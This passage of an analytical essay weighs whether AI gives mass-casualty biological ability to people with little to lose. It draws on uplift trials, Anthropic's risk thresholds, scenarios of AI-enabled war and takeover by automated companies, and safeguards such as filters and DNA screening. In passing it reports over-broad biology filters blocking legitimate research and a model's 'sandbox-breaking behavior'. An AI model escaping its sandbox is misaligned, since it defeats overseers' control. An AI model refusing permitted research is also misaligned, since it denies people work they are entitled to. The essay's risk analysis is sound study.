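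A larger number of capable people, E, tightens the bound on each person's rate of successful attacks but not the bound on the total rate. After y quiet years, multiplying the bound per person by E gives 3/y attacks a year, whatever E is. Ten quiet years are therefore compatible with an average of 0.3 attacks a year, or a 26 percent chance of at least one in any given year. If the number of capable people then grew tenfold and the newcomers behaved like the others, the same rate per person would mean an average of three attacks a year.

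The evidence about extinction is weaker still. As Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, no human would be left to study a terrorist attack that killed everyone. Suppose there were 200 planets like ours, 100 of them perfectly safe and 100 with a 90 percent chance that their inhabitants had wiped themselves out by now. About 110 planets would still have people on them, and historians on all 110 would find that nobody had ever destroyed their world. Counting planets suggests that these historians probably live on a safe one, since 100 of the 110 are safe. But none of them could have found anything else, and philosophers disagree about whether evidence that you were bound to see should reassure you.

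The problem is much smaller at Bostrom's threshold. An attack that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave most people alive to record it, so the absence of such attacks counts as evidence, although the bounds above show that it rules out little.

We know only about the smaller attacks and failed attempts that somebody noticed, which limits what we can learn from them. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, made people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars. Investigators took a year to learn that the outbreak was deliberate. A Japanese military attempt to infect members of a League of Nations commission in 1932 became public 62 years later. Carus thinks his list is virtually certain to be incomplete, and nobody knows how many cases are missing.

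Counts of attacks can also be too high. Carus looked at 54 alleged cases of biological terrorism and could substantiate only 27. Most of the confirmed cases with no identified culprit were anthrax hoaxes. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* similarly reports that few terrorists have considered using biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort to do so, and fewer still have tried.

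Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failures may also be a poor guide to a future success, because a successful attacker might lack the traits that made the others fail. R.I.S.E. talked to the wrong recruits, and Kaczynski wanted people to read his writing. The table would not include someone who told nobody, published nothing and was still working in the laboratory.

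## Whether AI gives destructive ability to people with little to lose

Most past attackers who wanted mass death had no means of causing it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argues that AI could give such people the means. He thinks ability and motive have usually belonged to different people, because those with the skill to release a plague tend to have a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting but can't make a plague. Amodei worries that an AI model could guide the loner through making one over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

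The danger can then grow much faster than the number of capable people. Suppose 8 million people can make a dangerous germ, but only one in 10 million of them wants to use it, because the training puts off most people who would. The expected number who are both able and willing is 0.8. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to another 8 million people, chosen at random, and one in a million of them is willing. That adds eight to the expected number, so doubling the number of capable people raises the number who are also willing elevenfold, to 8.8.

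*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), expresses less concern about complete novices. It suggests that lone attackers mainly gain information and help with problems from AI, and still struggle with the physical work. People with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, AI would help a failed biology student more than a drifter with no training. The student has less to lose than a professor, so this still partly supports Amodei's argument.

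### Whether they would bother

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could use AI to make a biological weapon may not want to. The weapon might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. Making it could also take months, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience.

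Olvera's finding that attackers tend to prefer bombs and guns supports this objection. But the objection is mostly separate from the dependence argument. Apart from fearing infection, the loner in this account holds back because the project is slow and unappealing, not because he would lose a job or a family.

Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". A loner's motives can change for no obvious reason, and committed terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, will put in a lot of time and effort. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to choose germs. Advances in biology might also let attackers choose their victims more precisely, which would remove one drawback of using germs.

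He would bet against an attack happening soon after one becomes widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up over time. Suppose that each year eight more people both want to release a plague and could do it with AI's help, and that one in 100 of them has the patience to try. The chance of at least one attempt is about 8 percent in any one year and about 55 percent over ten years. If only one in 10,000 had the patience, the ten-year chance would be under 1 percent. So impatience could protect us quite well, but only if nearly all of these people are impatient, and an attack will take less patience as AI does more of the work.

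### What the trials found

All this assumes that AI can make up for missing skill. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a dangerous task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

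The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease as a stand-in. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly every stage of the work. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

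So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The five people who succeeded without AI are a little worrying too. About one novice in fifteen managed the core tasks using only the internet, so inexperience isn't a complete barrier. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and nobody had to do the whole project. A loner would have to get a laboratory and materials and carry out the full project without attracting attention.

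AI helped far more with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and could not use AI. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices didn't get all the help the models could give.

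The two studies are compatible, because a person can know what to do and still fail to do it. The same caution applies to Amodei's statement that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In one of the company's trials, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, but a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

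### Newer models

The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and some of the novices' difficulties came from the models themselves. In the laboratory trial, AI often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the hardest tasks. Hong and colleagues note that more specialized tools have since reduced such errors. People are also learning to use AI better, and 40 percent of the trial's AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But we also can't assume that novices' results will improve in step with the models, since a model that knows more biology doesn't necessarily improve anyone's manual skill.

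Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that people overrate the barrier posed by hands-on work and that current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a known virus. They still conclude that the uplift so far is mainly digital, and they know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

Some newer tests also stop at written plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a rival model that people can already use. The comparison can show whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from Kimi K3, but not how dangerous the two models are. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

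Anthropic publishes a judgment about biological risk with each major model, using two thresholds. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the point at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

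Anthropic treats its recent top models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it has become less sure about CB-2. In June 2026 it called its decision that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it made the same decision about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, found that model only modestly different.

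In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, quotes the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model to write research reports, and graders estimated that reproducing them without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still cited barely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small changes. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but he wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed it, and he doubts that these tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the earlier decision also rested mostly on the model's poor judgment in tests with people.

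CB-1 is the relevant threshold for Amodei's loner, and Anthropic already acts as if its models have crossed it. A novice with Claude may still be unable to make a weapon, because meaningful help may not be enough and the public versions have filters. Known weapons would probably kill far fewer people than Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion, and Amodei writes of casualties "potentially in the millions or more". For now, there is much better evidence that AI could help a loner carry out a terrible attack than that it could help him end civilization.

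### When AI replaces the helpers

AI could make attacks easier even for people who already have the skill, because they would need fewer helpers. Fewer people would then know of the plan who might refuse or go to the police, as two of R.I.S.E.'s recruits did.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of which helpers AI could replace. It tests AI systems on biology tasks that involve several steps and software tools, and the leading systems match or exceed human experts. One model also wrote instructions that a robot followed to assemble DNA in a real laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe another system in which AI and a two-armed robot grow cells about as well as people do. In the earlier example, if machines did the work of 45 members of a fifty-person plot, its chance of staying secret would rise from 8 percent to 77 percent.

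An AI model can also refuse, but it has no family or pension to lose, so whether it refuses depends on its training. Anthropic's written principles for Claude, for example, flatly forbid helping to make biological weapons. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike. If a plot needs five participants and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five agree is one in 100,000 if they are people who decide independently, but one in ten if they are copies of a model that always respond in the same way. This uniformity helps if the developer can make refusal very reliable, because the model will then refuse every plotter who asks.

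Amodei worries even more about governments and other powerful groups that might use AI to seize power. Dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and most of these people are only willing to be so cruel. A government with millions of armed drones might not need those people. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". The people giving the orders may have a great deal to lose, but other people's willingness to refuse has done much to restrain rulers.

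### When states and companies need fewer people

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how automation could make countries less dependent on each other. Its scenarios are meant to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and the paper doesn't present them as inevitable.

In one scenario, robots take over mining, farming, manufacturing and defence, so countries need less from each other. Each country begins to treat the others as expendable and expects them to treat it the same way. Leaders program their drones to attack automatically if a rival crosses certain lines, and a series of small violations grows into a war that kills almost everyone.

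In another scenario, robotics companies build robots that can mine, manufacture and make more robots, so the companies no longer need the outside economy. The companies come into conflict with governments. One company secretly develops a disease, along with a vaccine for its own staff, hoping to use the vaccine to bargain for their safety. When the fighting gets worse, it releases the disease. The bargaining fails, and most people die. The company's leaders want to live and expect to, but they no longer think they need everyone else.

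In the comparison W > V + c, only the part of V that a person expects to lose counts. Suppose a ruler would gain 30 from a war that costs 10 to fight. If the war would also cut off foreign food and machine parts worth 80 to him, he won't start it, because 30 is less than 80 + 10. If robots replace most of those imports, so that he would lose only 10, he will start the war even if he is richer than before, because 30 is more than 10 + 10.

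The scenarios probably put too much weight on trade. European countries traded heavily with each other in 1914 and went to war anyway, and nuclear weapons would still threaten a self-sufficient country. The idea that automation could make large numbers of people seem unnecessary is harder to dismiss, since rulers and employers have often tolerated people because they needed their labour.

Automation could also leave ordinary people with less to lose. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he fears that some people will end up in an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". This might not produce many more attackers, since poverty only weakly predicts terrorism. But these people would have less of the stake in a functioning world that the dependence argument relies on, just as AI was making dangerous skills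 easier to get.

### Choosing safeguards

If people with a lot to lose can mostly be trusted, the obvious policy is to limit dangerous abilities to them. Anthropic does something like this. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and that an older model answers instead.

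These filters get in the way of many people who mean no harm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because the filters had been stopping too much legitimate work, but kept its restrictions on areas such as virology. The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, accuses the company of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". This complaint will persuade anyone who thinks dependence already restrains nearly everybody, since almost all the people the filters stop are harmless.

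If a tiny minority is enough for disaster, even good filters may not prevent it, because they will eventually let someone through. If eight people seek help making a plague and each has a 5 percent chance of getting past the filters, the chance that at least one gets help is 34 percent. Filters also protect only the models that have them. Chan and colleagues cite a study of biological AI tools in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone could download and run them.

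Amodei also worries that companies will drop the filters to save money, and so profit from a risk that everyone shares. He says the filters make up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He thinks governments should start by requiring companies to be open about risks, and that it may soon be time for laws specifically on biological weapons. He is usually sceptical about international agreements on AI but has some hope for one on biological weapons, because even dictatorships don't want large biological attacks.

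Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which AI model an attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous germ. US federal law did not require them to do this when Amodei wrote in January 2026. He cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Chan and colleagues agree that DNA orders are a natural place for a safeguard, but think AI-assisted design is making screening increasingly difficult.

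Filters and DNA screening do little to stop insiders, who may have permission to use the best models and order the materials. Laboratories can check their staff, but Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed a check for a steady career and a stable family. Laboratories would do better to also look for threats and grievances, and to require a second person for the most dangerous work.

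The same reasoning supports shared control of automated weapons. Amodei wants closer oversight of them, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. Shared control works best against a single reckless leader. It helps less if everyone who shares control fears the same enemy, and not at all if drones attack automatically before anyone can object.

Defences against disease, such as early detection, better protective equipment, faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air, are useful whichever position is right, because they also work against accidents and natural outbreaks. A filter has to stop every attacker, but these measures only have to reduce the average number of people each patient infects. If each patient infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air and masks reduce the average to 0.9, one case leads to about ten cases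 in total before the outbreak dies out. Amodei, like Sotos, still expects defence to lag behind attack.

Surveillance is the safeguard whose value depends most on which position is right. If dependence restrains almost everyone, watching the whole population has enormous drawbacks and little benefit. Surveillance is most tempting if there are a few thousand people whom nothing else will stop, but those people are very hard to identify. Suppose a system identified all 8,000 people in Bostrom's estimate and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other people. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every dangerous one.

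It would also give great power to whoever ran the system, and people with plenty to lose can misuse power too. Amodei fears that AI could read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with a government. Critch and Tsimerman leave the choice of safeguards to others, but point out that most solutions require deciding how much liberty to give up for security. Amodei regards mass surveillance of a country's own citizens as entirely illegitimate. He would support new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, because American law would probably allow the government to record every conversation in a public place, and AI could now analyse them all.
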